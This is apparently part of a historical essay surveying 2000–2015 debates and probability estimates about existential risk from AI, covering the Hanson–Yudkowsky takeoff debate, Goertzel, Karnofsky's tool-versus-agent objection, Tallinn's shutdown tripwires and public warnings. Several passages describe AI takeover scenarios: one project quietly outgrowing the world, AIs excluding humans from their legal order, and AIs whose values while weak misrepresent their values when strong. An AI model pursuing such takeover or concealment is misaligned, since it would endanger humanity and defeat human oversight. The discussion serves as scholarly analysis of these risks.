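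Defenders reply that the danger is temporary, because humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which it will be spread across many planets or have much better protection. This reply suits AI better than asteroids, because Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI to protect people from every other danger, while a shield against asteroids does nothing about wars or diseases. If a donor gives even a 1% chance that the risk falls almost to zero after this century, the expected number of future lives is at least 10¹⁴, and reducing the risk by 10⁻⁸ saves a million lives in expectation. But she is then also guessing that superintelligence would keep humanity safe for millions of centuries, and she has even less evidence for this than for the risk itself.

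Thorstad also objects to the size of the population Bostrom assumed. Bostrom counted the people the Earth or the stars could support, but people may choose to have far fewer children than there is room for, as they have in most rich countries. Copies of simulated minds would not be limited in this way, but people may never make them, and they may not be conscious. Bostrom's 1% discount was meant to cover such doubts, but a critic could ask why it should not be far smaller, such as a millionth of 1%.

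These objections have much less force against Salamon's calculation, because she left out future generations. They also don't refute a moderate version of Bostrom's argument. Future Matters, a newsletter on the long-term future, quotes the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who think that people unsure whether possible future lives count should still give them some value. So many lives are at stake, they argue, that reducing the risk of extinction will often be highly cost-effective, "as long as we have some understanding of what will reduce that risk". For AI in 2009, donors lacked that understanding more than anything else, and Salamon used her 30% figure in its place.

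## Why contemporaries doubted the estimates

People rejected the early estimates for different reasons. Some thought an AI catastrophe was improbable, some thought it was too far off to worry about yet, and others doubted that anyone could do anything useful about it in 2010. A person could hold one of these views without the others. Robin Hanson thought Yudkowsky's feared scenario was unlikely, but told an audience in 2011 that somebody ought to be working on it and that Yudkowsky looked like a good candidate. In a post for GiveWell (2010), Holden Karnofsky wrote that the risks from AI were enormous and that it was a shame so many people laughed them off, but that he did not consider the Singularity Institute a strong opportunity for donors.

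Suppose, hypothetically, that the risk is 10%, and that safety research can remove a tenth of it if people wait until they know how AI will work, but only a hundredth if they start decades earlier. Late research then lowers the risk by one percentage point and early research by a tenth of a point. A critic who thinks early research is a tenth as useful as its supporters claim will value it the same as a critic who accepts their view of its usefulness but thinks the risk is 1%, though the two disagree about how dangerous AI is.

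### Hanson's doubts about a sudden takeover

Hanson doubted that one small AI project could go from unnoticed to ruling the world while everyone else fell behind. He accepted that machines would eventually outdo people at almost every mental task. In a later statement of his views, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he expected a transition of about a decade, sometime in the next few centuries, after which the world economy might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. He thought AI was the most likely cause.

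In the debate he and Yudkowsky began on their shared blog in 2008, Hanson described an imaginary company, UberTool, that makes tools for improving its own tools. It keeps its best improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. The team had understood the computer, the most powerful invention of the century, before almost anyone else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small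 ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

For AI, he distinguished a system's architecture, its most basic design, from its content, the many separate pieces of knowledge and skill it contains. If AIs improve mainly by gaining content, which developers can sell and copy, the whole industry may grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead. One project could take over only if architecture mattered most and somebody found a long series of powerful improvements to it. Hanson had worked in AI for nine years and had mostly seen variations on a few old designs. Even twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by only about a million:

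2²⁰ ≈ 1,000,000

He guessed that an AI would have to grow by a factor of more than 10²⁰ to go from insignificance to world domination. Growth by a factor of 10²⁰ takes about 66 doublings, or one every two and a half hours if it happens within a week.

Yudkowsky replied that growth of twenty orders of magnitude in a week did not sound right to him either. He expected that an AI would take some years of work to reach a critical point, then grow by two to six orders of magnitude before it developed nanotechnology, and grow more after that. He said his argument would still hold if the takeoff took two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI were visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

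Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about which past event an AI takeoff would resemble. Hanson counted three great accelerations in history, which came with the first humans, farming and industry. He thought pioneers had gained less each time, mainly because information leaked more easily. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely. Farming spread about half through farmers taking territory and half through neighbours copying them or interbreeding with them. Edinburgh gained something from its early part in the Industrial Revolution, but did not take over the world. Yudkowsky expected AI to be more like the first humans. He observed that AI projects of the day shared little of their content, much as species do not share genes. He also argued that more minds are not equivalent to a better mind, since four chimpanzees together have as much brain volume as one human but cannot do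 one person's work.

Yudkowsky thought the brain's many visible flaws showed that an AI could become much more intelligent than humans. Hanson accepted that better designs probably existed but saw no reason to think anyone would find them quickly. He said that noticing a car's bumper is too heavy does not tell you how to make a car.

### The probability Hanson gave

The clearest figure for Hanson's view comes second-hand, from a LessWrong reader who reported that Hanson put the chance of an AI "foom" that destroys the world at about 1% and considered this high enough to justify precautions. Another reader explained that the 1% covered only an AI built by a very small group, which starts with a millionth or less of the world economy and very quickly outgrows the rest. It left out AI built by governments or large companies, wars caused by an AI arms race, and competition among machines that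 slowly destroys everything people value. Hanson reportedly put the total existential risk from AI, including software copies of human brains, at 1% to 50%.

Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears?*, later put the probability at "much less than one percent" that an AI would suddenly grow, become an agent and radically change its goals without its owners noticing. He argued that technologies rarely advance in one great leap, improve a broad range of abilities, or stay secret within one project for long, and that all three together are rarer still. This scenario has more conditions than the earlier one, so the lower figure does not show that he had become less worried.

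Yudkowsky's best reply applied even if no single AI won. He said it was much easier to argue that AIs would not leave each other behind than that they would not leave humans behind. If AIs as a group did not care about people, they could all gain by agreeing to cut slow, defenceless humans out of their legal system. Hanson answered that the AIs would need property rights and contracts to keep the peace among themselves, and that exterminating humans would threaten those institutions. History gives only limited support for this. European settlers in America and Australia enforced property law among themselves while taking land from the people already living there, and the settlers' own property rights survived.

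Later progress has supported parts of both views. By 2026 several companies were competing closely to build the most capable AI, with far more money than a small team in a basement would have, and had trained their systems on an enormous amount of human writing. This is closer to Hanson's picture than to Yudkowsky's. But Open Philanthropy (2016) recorded Hanson's belief that intelligence is probably divided much as an economy is into industries, so that an advance like Google's in software gives a firm little advantage elsewhere. That belief looks weaker now that the same model can translate, write programs and prove theorems. AI also writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, which is an early form of the feedback Yudkowsky expected, though this is happening at several companies at once.

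Some economists thought Hanson took the idea of superintelligence too seriously. Writing for Econlib in 2013, Bryan Caplan agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually, but was surprised that Hanson found the idea plausible at all. Caplan thought that observing the world was a better way to learn about it than imagining a mind that keeps making itself smarter. There was little to observe in 2013, but what people have observed since then has made superintelligence harder to dismiss.

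### The AAAI panel

A group of leading AI researchers were also sceptical, but explained their reasons in much less detail. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a study of the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Tom Dietterich. They discussed the subject by email and phone for several months, then met at Asilomar in California in February 2009.

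In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group that studied these questions suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely. Horvitz and Selman gave no probability and did not say how many panelists disagreed.

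The panel also gave few reasons for its doubts. One was the field's slow pace, which AI researchers openly called somewhat disappointing. The panel met at Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had gathered there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA, but Horvitz and Selman stressed that the situations were different. The biologists had recently gained the ability to alter genetic material and had just observed a moratorium on the research, while AI was progressing steadily and needed no such emergency measures. Horvitz and Selman also linked the public's fears to novels, films and futurists, and thought these fears drew attention away from nearer problems, such as privacy, criminals who might use AI to improve computer viruses, and legal liability when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake.

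Neither reason shows that advanced AI would be safe. Slow progress suggests that the danger is distant, and a fear can be correct even if people got it from a film. The panel also proposed explaining to the public why scientists felt comfortable, but a LessWrong reader looked for that explanation and could not find it. The panel supported research on checking the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study how likely one was.

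Researchers outside the panel sometimes relied on their own experience of how hard the work was. In *Is AI scary?*, Dechter (2013) responded to a newspaper article by the philosopher Huw Price about the possible dangers of a singularity. Dechter was not "remotely worried", and mentioned the many months he had been toiling on an AI algorithm. His experience was good evidence about the state of AI in 2013 but little evidence about AI in 2040.

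About five years after the study, Selman, the panel's co-chair, wrote in *Intelligence Explosion* that a good fraction of AI researchers now thought progress was accelerating dramatically, mainly because machines were at last beginning to see and hear. For decades, researchers had developed planning and reasoning methods on the assumption that something else would supply the perception. Even Stanley, the robot car of 2005, drove "blind". Selman acknowledged that the field had not predicted the success of deep learning and that many researchers had abandoned neural networks. Slow progress had partly reassured the panel, whose members, despite their expertise, did not foresee that it was about to speed up.

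Selman still thought common sense might be a serious obstacle. His example was a large ball that crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", where the reader has to work out whether "it" means the ball or the table. Language models now answer such questions easily. Opinion among researchers has also moved much further, and more than half of those in the survey that Sandle reported wanted a slowdown or a halt. Later events have weakened the panel's objection more than any of the other early ones.

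### Goertzel and the missing argument

Ben Goertzel had held the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute. In 2008 the institute and his company, Novamente, jointly funded OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. When he wrote a blog post about his own AI work in October 2010, many of the institute's supporters replied that building AGI without a proof of its safety was essentially the same as killing everyone, and one compared it to committing the Holocaust.

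Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, answered them. He defined the "Scary Idea" as the claim that progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, and had found no clear argument for this claim. He therefore put one together from what the institute's supporters had told him:

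1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would probably soon drift away from them.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself very fast, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless such an AGI started from a provably friendly design, it would probably not respect humans' right to exist.

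Goertzel accepted that the conclusion made sense if the premises were true. He found the first premise reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. He rejected the second because human values have already changed a great deal and seem fairly robust. He thought an AGI could improve itself very fast, but only after it had clearly shown the intelligence of a very clever human, which he expected to happen gradually. He had no strong sense of how likely the fourth premise was, and he gave no percentage for any premise.

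A LessWrong reader objected that he had misunderstood the second premise. The main danger, the reader argued, was that programmers would fail to give an AGI roughly human values in the first place, not that it would drift away from them later. This is a good reply, because human values changed over the centuries among people who shared the same kind of brain, so those changes are poor evidence about a machine that never had such values.

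Goertzel's essay is most effective against people who thought catastrophe was nearly certain. He agreed that AGI might wipe out humanity, but said that showing that something scary is possible is very different from showing that it is likely. He listed Bostrom among those who rejected the "Scary Idea", the claim that extinction is highly likely, although Bostrom had put the total existential risk at 25% or more. Someone who put the risk from AI at 10% would reject it too. The essay therefore challenges Salamon's estimate of 80% for AI without safeguards, but hardly affects the 5% estimate from the Oxford conference.

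Muehlhauser and Goertzel later agreed, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), that humanity was on a risky course in general. Goertzel called it "almost obvious" that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, and a reader wondered how he could still reject the Scary Idea. The same distinction makes his views consistent, since "could destroy" is a much weaker claim than "will probably destroy".

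### Proof or experiment

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a real machine depends on the laws of physics, which scientists may revise, and on an exact definition of safety, which nobody had. He thought his own design, GOLEM, might lead to a provably safe AGI, but it would need far too much computing power to be practical.

He preferred to learn from experiments in which researchers would build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, robot maids and video game characters, and study their ethics as well as their intelligence. People could then decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technologies. In the meantime, he worried more about malicious people using early AGIs for destruction. He also thought people would die if advanced AGI, which could cure diseases, were delayed, and suggested that those who held back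 beneficial AGI over speculative fears were "killing my grandma".

AI companies have since taken an approach much closer to Goertzel's than to the institute's. They build systems without proofs of safety, test how they behave and try to correct them. This supports his view that experiments would teach people a great deal, but does not show that experiments are enough. In 2008, Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's worry that an AI's values when it is weak are a poor guide to its values when it is strong. If that is right, tests on weaker systems could be reassuring even if stronger ones would be dangerous.

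Other critics wanted the institute to publish its case in full. Goertzel complained that when he asked its supporters why AGI would kill everyone, they usually told him the argument was very complex and that he would understand it if he read LessWrong. Kruel had found the same problem earlier in 2010. He called the institute's estimates "a castle in the air" because they supported one another but he could not tell whether any of them had a sound basis.

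That November, in *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, Kruel (2010) listed the subjects he thought a proper paper should cover, including the feasibility of provably safe AGI, the disagreement of most AI scientists, and what the Fermi paradox implies about AI. He also asked whether superhuman intelligence would be a serious danger without something like advanced nanotechnology. The question was useful because Yudkowsky expected an AI to gain physical power by developing nanotechnology. If such technology is impossible, an AI would depend on people and their factories for longer, giving them more time to stop it.

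Critics had asked for a written argument, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) was a book-length one, but Hanson thought it neglected the most important point. He said that Bostrom wrote a lot about controlling a fast-growing AI and almost nothing about why one project would outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson had read a few dozen reviews of the book, and only two mentioned this problem.

### How soon AI would arrive

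*Other Existential Risks* (2010) questioned Yudkowsky's claim that people would build a superintelligence in "one to ten decades and probably on the lower side of that". The essay's writer agreed that AI should be the top priority if this was true, but knew of no detailed explanation for the estimate from Yudkowsky or anyone else at the institute. The essay suggested that AI might be so far off that humanity would first have to survive other dangers without its help. It also called for a numerical comparison between work on AI and work on other existential risks.

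Carl Shulman, who had contributed to the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate, replied with three reasons to expect AI within a century. Much more time remained before 2100 than had passed since the field began. Computer hardware was improving predictably, which would help some algorithms directly, make experiments cheaper and attract more researchers. Brain scanning was also improving quickly and might show how intelligence works.

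The critic was right that this was a sketch rather than a detailed defence, but Shulman's point about hardware held up well. According to Selman, the main ideas behind neural networks dated from the mid-1980s and needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data before they worked. Brain scanning was much less important to that success. One LessWrong sceptic saw no evidence that AI would soon jump from below the level of insects to above that of orangutans, but by 2026 AI was solving famous mathematical problems. The sceptic also thought that even after such a jump, machines would probably need 50 to 100 years to get as far ahead of people as people are of orangutans.

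Progress in AI has been uneven, however. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson argued that people could not yet reproduce all of an insect's small, messy problem-solving, even with enough computing power. AI's ability in mathematics does not refute this, but it shows that an AI can overtake people at intellectual work without first mastering everything an insect can do.

*Other Existential Risks* also criticised appeals to intelligence as a substitute for evidence. When Kruel questioned the institute's claims, Yudkowsky had told him that his smart friends and favourite science-fiction writers were nowhere near LessWrong's standards of rationality. The essay's counterexample was Alexander Grothendieck, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century, whose brilliance in one field had not made him a good judge of how to save humanity. He left his research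 institute in 1970 and founded an ecological group to work for human survival, but colleagues found him naive and ineffective at politics. In 2014 the essay's writer added that Yudkowsky's institute had changed so much that the criticisms no longer applied.

Even people who expected AI soon could think it was too early to act. *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (Hanson, 2017) compared AIs with companies and governments, which are already more powerful and in some ways cleverer than any individual. People usually keep these organizations under control through law, competition, social norms and politics, without approving their every action or knowing their exact motives. Hanson argued that if AIs develop gradually, people can control them in similar ways and deal with new problems as they appear. In his view, the main reason to start early was the possibility of a sudden takeover, which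 would leave no time to correct a mistake. Anyone who thought this unlikely should therefore value immediate work much less.

The comparison is weaker if AIs come to do most of the work of courts, companies and governments, because the institutions meant to restrain them would then depend on them. Hanson argued for waiting partly because people understood so little about the design and motives of future AI. Now that researchers have powerful systems to study, the same reasoning supports much more safety work than it did in 2010 or 2017.

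### Tools and agents

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) questioned whether the institute was working on the right problem. He argued that it had neglected the difference between an "agent", which acts to achieve a goal, and a "tool", which works out an answer and leaves people to decide what to do. His example, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. It plans routes much better than he could, but it does not try to maximise anything in the world, and the driver can ignore the route it suggests.

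Readers argued that such a tool might even find ways to improve its own code. It would display the improved code, and a person would decide whether to install it. AI developed this way could become extremely capable while staying under human control. The institute's plan to give a powerful agent exactly the right goals might then add to the danger.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky classed Karnofsky's tool as a "planning Oracle" that does not modify itself. He argued that a driver can easily judge a route because she knows where she wants to go and can see when a road leads into a lake, but a plan to cure cancer might have ten thousand steps that no human could check. The people making the final decision might therefore not understand what they were approving. The machine would also need to rank its plans, and if the ranking left out something people care about, the top-ranked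 plan might destroy it.

In another reply, a reader pointed out that tools would be at a commercial disadvantage, since a stock-trading program that only advises humans will lose to programs that trade by themselves in milliseconds. Others defended the institute by saying that nobody before Karnofsky had distinguished tools from oracles, so it could hardly have answered him in advance.

The commercial reply has held up well. Language models at first resembled Karnofsky's tools, since they answered a question and then waited for the next one. Developers soon found that they could let the same models use computers and carry out long tasks, and by 2026 companies were selling them as agents. After OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, one LessWrong reader concluded that it was hard to keep agency out of any very capable system. Karnofsky was right that highly useful tools were possible,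 but people also wanted agents, so his distinction is a weak reason to expect safety.

### Whether early work could help

Karnofsky had doubted the usefulness of early safety research since at least 2011, when he discussed it with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a supporter of the institute. In the exchange, which GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn suggested developing "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if it behaved unexpectedly. Tallinn admitted that their value was hard to assess because nobody knew how much time would pass before anyone needed them, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue.

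A LessWrong reader made the same objection, but put the chance of a very fast takeoff at 10% to 20%, far above Hanson's 1%. The reader thought that if AI developed more slowly, later research would make most early work obsolete. On this view, a donation in 2012 could achieve very little even if the danger was considerable. The reader also expected people to adjust their solutions as they went along, so they would not need a perfect one when the first useful AGI appeared.

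Karnofsky also complained that the institute was not competent enough to deserve donations. Luke Muehlhauser, its director, largely accepted this. In his first response, he said Karnofsky's objections were either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. He put the objection about tools in the second group. He also said the institute was making comprehensive changes, and Karnofsky had a generally positive impression of the new leadership.

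Muehlhauser's fuller reply did not persuade Karnofsky, who thought it showed how good it would be to solve the problem of AI risk, but not how likely a donor was to help solve it. They also disagreed about which charities to compare the institute with. Karnofsky wanted to include every charity that asks for money, not just the few that worked on AI or existential risk. Bad management at the institute would be a good reason to give elsewhere, but it would not be evidence about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

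Karnofsky later changed his mind, and by 2016 he had made AI risk a priority at Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell. He explained that he had once assumed AI experts had strong reasons for not worrying but hadn't bothered to explain them, and he had thought the difference between tools and agents was probably one of those reasons. After getting to know more experts, he no longer believed they had such reasons.

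## Warnings from well-known scientists and business figures

Most people did not know any AI experts, and heard about the danger from a software pioneer, a famous physicist and a few rich businessmen, hardly any of whom did AI research. Between 2000 and 2015 they warned that AI might end humanity, but they almost never said how likely this was.

### Bill Joy's article

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in the April 2000 issue of Wired that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans extinct. His article, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), said that a 1998 conversation with Kurzweil had first alarmed him. It also drew on Drexler, on the roboticist Hans Moravec, and on a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose crimes Joy condemned but whose reasoning he felt he had to answer.

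Joy thought these technologies were more dangerous than nuclear weapons because their products could copy themselves, while a bomb explodes only once. If a machine made one copy of itself a day, and every copy did the same, there would be more than a billion of them after 30 days (2³⁰). Joy also expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, rather than the rare materials and large facilities needed for nuclear weapons, so a small group or even one person could cause a disaster.

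Bill Joy expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought that might be enough to build an intelligent robot, and that a robot species would then be only a small step away. Moravec had described how humans might then lose out to robots. Robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live, much as mammals from North America once displaced South America's marsupials. Yudkowsky mainly feared that someone would give a machine the wrong goal, but Moravec's scenario doesn't require that mistake.

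Joy worried much less about software that copies itself, because he thought it could at worst disable a machine or bring down a network. This part of his argument now looks weak. Nobody has built a robot species, and the most capable AI of 2026 is software that its owners can run in thousands of copies.

### The odds Joy borrowed

Joy wrote that Leslie had concluded that the risk of human extinction was "at least 30 percent". Joy added that Kurzweil, who had always been accused of being an optimist, believed people had "a better than even chance of making it through".

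Leslie had expressed the same figure as an encouragingly high chance of surviving the next five centuries, but Joy left out the time span and Leslie's positive framing. Anyone who took the 30% as the risk for the new century would have overstated Leslie's estimate about fourfold. The estimate also covered many dangers unrelated to Joy's three technologies. The list that Times Higher Education printed includes volcanoes, supernovas and an unwillingness to bring up children.

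In a note, Joy said that the probability would be substantially higher for anyone who accepted the doomsday argument. Leslie's estimate seems to have included that argument already. Smith (1998), in *John Leslie, The End Of The World*, reported a private message in which Leslie gave his estimate as 5% before the doomsday argument and 30% after it. Joy's readers might therefore have counted the argument twice. Joy also did not tell readers who rejected the argument that they should lower the figure to about 5%.

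Leslie also told Smith that he had stopped at 30% because he thought the future might not be fully determined. If the number of people who will ever live is not yet settled, it is harder to treat yourself as a random draw from all of them. This may help explain why the book's figure is lower than the 40% in his article.

Joy gave no source for Kurzweil's odds, and "making it through" is vague. Kurzweil would have counted merging with machines as survival, but Joy thought that people who moved their minds into machines might well lose their humanity. If that loss counts as a bad outcome, the chance of a bad outcome would be higher than Kurzweil's odds imply.

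Joy gave no probability of his own, but he wrote that a revised calculation before the first atomic bomb test had put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. Leslie's figure of 30% is 100,000 times as high, although it covers five centuries rather than one explosion.

### A reply to Joy

Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up research into the most dangerous technologies. His model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, which came before the 1972 treaty on such weapons. He admitted that checking whether companies complied would be much harder, because the new technologies had so many commercial uses.

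In April 2000, John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid of the University of California, Berkeley, replied to Joy in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000). They accused him of "tunnel vision" because he looked at technology and left out society. They recalled that futurists in the 1950s had predicted a small nuclear reactor in every home, but protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties had then slowed nuclear power to a crawl. They added that genetically modified food had seemed unstoppable a year earlier, but its makers now faced consumer boycotts.

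They also objected that futurists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", because the remaining steps look easy to them once somebody has taken the first. Chemists had made a simple molecule that copied itself, but that was a very long way from a species of robots.

This is a good argument against treating disaster as inevitable, but it is weaker as reassurance, because the public had decades to react to nuclear power and could see the accidents. Brown and Duguid said that gloomy prophets such as Thomas Malthus had helped prevent what they predicted, so the reassurance depends on people listening to the warning. They were also unfair to say that Joy had thought little about how to respond, since he spent a good part of his article on relinquishment and how to verify it.

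They called worries about robots premature, arguing that robots could not learn in any significant way and that without learning, common sense would stay out of reach for a long time. That was a reasonable description of robots in 2000, but deep learning later removed much of the obstacle.

### The Cambridge centre

In November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced plans for a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, or CSER. The philosopher Huw Price founded it that year with Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, according to CSER's *Huw Price*. Tallinn already supported the Singularity Institute, so he linked the new centre to that older circle. Rees and Price had standing in a famous university, which the institute lacked. The founders wanted to give the subject academic respectability.

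The centre was to study several technologies, but newspapers were most interested in AI. The Associated Press's *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012) reported Price's fear that computers would start directing resources towards their own goals at the expense of what humans care about. He compared this to how people have threatened other animals by spreading across the planet and using up what those animals need. This is similar to Yudkowsky's point about atoms.

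Price gave no probability and was vague about the date. IT Pro's *Cambridge University boffins to combat rise of the machines* quotes him as saying that intelligence might well escape "the constraints of biology" at some point "this century or next", a period of nearly two hundred years. The article's subheading mentioned ways to see off a "Terminator-style threat", which bore little resemblance to what Price had described.

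### The statements of 2014 and 2015

The best-known warnings came within about a year of each other.

| Speaker | Date | What they said about AI | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek | 1 May 2014 | Creating it might be the last event in human history, unless people learn to avoid the risks | How likely this is |
| Elon Musk | 2 August 2014 | "Potentially more dangerous than nukes" | Whether an AI disaster is more likely than nuclear war, or only worse |
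| Elon Musk | 24 October 2014 | Probably "our biggest existential threat" | How big the biggest threat is |
| Elon Musk | November 2014 | A risk of something "seriously dangerous" within five years, or ten at most | How likely it is, and what counts |
| Stephen Hawking | 2 December 2014 | It "could spell the end of the human race" | How likely this is, and when |
| Bill Gates | 28 January 2015 | Superintelligence will be "a concern" a few decades after machines take over many jobs | How great a concern |
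| Sam Altman | February 2015 | Superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's continued existence | How great the threat is |
| Sam Altman | June 2015 | It will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" | Whether he meant it |

None of them gave a percentage. Only Altman's last remark implies one, since "probably" normally means more than 50%.

The first statement appeared in The Independent when *Transcendence*, a film about a superintelligent machine, was in cinemas. Three of the four writers were physicists, and Russell was an AI researcher. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Stephen Hawking*, argued that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain. Machines might then improve themselves repeatedly, as Good had suggested. The argument shows that superintelligence is possible, but not that it is likely or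 would be hostile. Their complaint about the lack of preparation needed less support. They wrote that if aliens announced their arrival a few decades ahead, people would do more than promise to leave the lights on, yet very few researchers were working on how to prepare for AI.

Hawking's more famous sentence was an answer to a question about his speech equipment, which used a basic form of AI. He told the BBC that a full AI would redesign itself ever faster, and that humans, limited by slow evolution, could not compete. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also quotes Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter expected full AI within a few decades and thought it might help people, ignore them or conceivably destroy them, but he was betting on a good result. The two men may have disagreed less than the headline suggests, because both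 thought destruction was possible and neither said how probable it was.

Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, spoke about AI most often. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reports that he called AI the biggest existential threat in answer to an audience question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and prefaced the remark with "If I were to guess". He also wanted some regulation of AI. He could have ranked AI first and still put its risk at only 1%, if he thought every other risk was smaller.

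Musk's remark about five or ten years looks more testable. According to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*, he wrote it in a comment on the website Edge that later disappeared. The ten years ended in November 2024 without an AI catastrophe. But Musk had predicted a *risk* of something dangerous, so he could say the risk was real and people were lucky.

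A Reddit user asked Gates how much of an existential threat superintelligence would be, according to Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence*. Gates replied that he was in the camp that was concerned, that he agreed with Musk, and that he did not understand why some people were not worried. He did not say how large he thought the threat was.

Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, explained his reasoning most fully. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman (2015) wrote that some other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. Invented numbers show how a less likely event can carry a greater risk of extinction. If a terrible virus has a 20% chance of appearing and a 1% chance of then killing everyone, the extinction risk is 0.2%. If superhuman AI has a 10% chance of appearing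 and a 20% chance of then killing everyone, the risk is 2%. The medians from the Oxford conference had a similar pattern.

Altman thought an AI could wipe out humanity without being evil. He compared this to people washing their hands because bacteria get in the way, not because they wish the bacteria ill. He said it was very hard to know whether such an AI was ten years or a hundred years away, and he thought people might not be able to survive it.

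Altman's remark in June was more flippant. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) records that he told a conference that AI would probably end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Treating this as an estimate of "over 50%" would be a mistake, but he was at least partly serious, because he also said that in President Obama's place he might spend $100 billion on AI safety. By the end of the year, he and Musk had helped to found OpenAI.

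### The influence of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book connects many of these statements. Musk recommended it in the same tweet that compared AI with nuclear weapons. Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. Gates agreed with Musk, and The Fiscal Times (2015) traced Musk's concern to Bostrom. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a long profile of Bostrom in The New Yorker, reports that Gates later recommended the book too.

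The book can't have been the source of all the warnings, because the article in The Independent came out before it. But that article named Bostrom's institute and MIRI among the few places that studied the problem, and CSER's *Complacency in the face of AI risk* lists Hawking, Russell and Tegmark as advisers to the Cambridge centre. CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* mentions that Musk had also joined the centre's advisory board. Scientific American had another explanation, that Gates, Hawking and Musk were all responding to an initiative by Tegmark. This doesn't fit very well with how two of them came to comment, since Gates was answering a stranger on the internet and Hawking was answering a question about his voice.

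As in the early risk community, agreement among these people is weak evidence, because Gates may have relied on Musk and Musk on Bostrom. It still has some value because it shows that several intelligent people found Bostrom's argument convincing.

The warnings also became blunter as they spread. Bostrom's book on AI grew out of a chapter in a planned book about all existential risks. He wrote in the AI book that many of its points were "probably wrong", and added in a note that he did not know which ones. The warnings on Twitter left out this caveat. His survey with Müller had produced percentages for the chance of an existential catastrophe, but none of the well-known scientists and business figures quoted them.

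### The open letter of January 2015

Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. In January 2015 he hosted a private meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers, legal scholars and people who worked on AI safety. He told Khatchadourian that these groups met so rarely that someone advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fist fights. The institute then published an open letter, which many prominent AI researchers signed.

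The short, mild letter said that AI research was making steady progress, that its benefits could be huge, and that people should learn how to gain them while avoiding "potential pitfalls". It called for more research to make AI "robust and beneficial". A longer attached document listed research topics, from legal liability for driverless cars to the control of a superintelligence.

The letter itself did not mention extinction or superintelligence, and it gave no probability or date. It repeated, almost word for word, a sentence from the article in The Independent about how everything civilisation offers is a product of human intelligence. The article warned soon after that sentence that AI might be the last event in history, while the letter mentioned only pitfalls.

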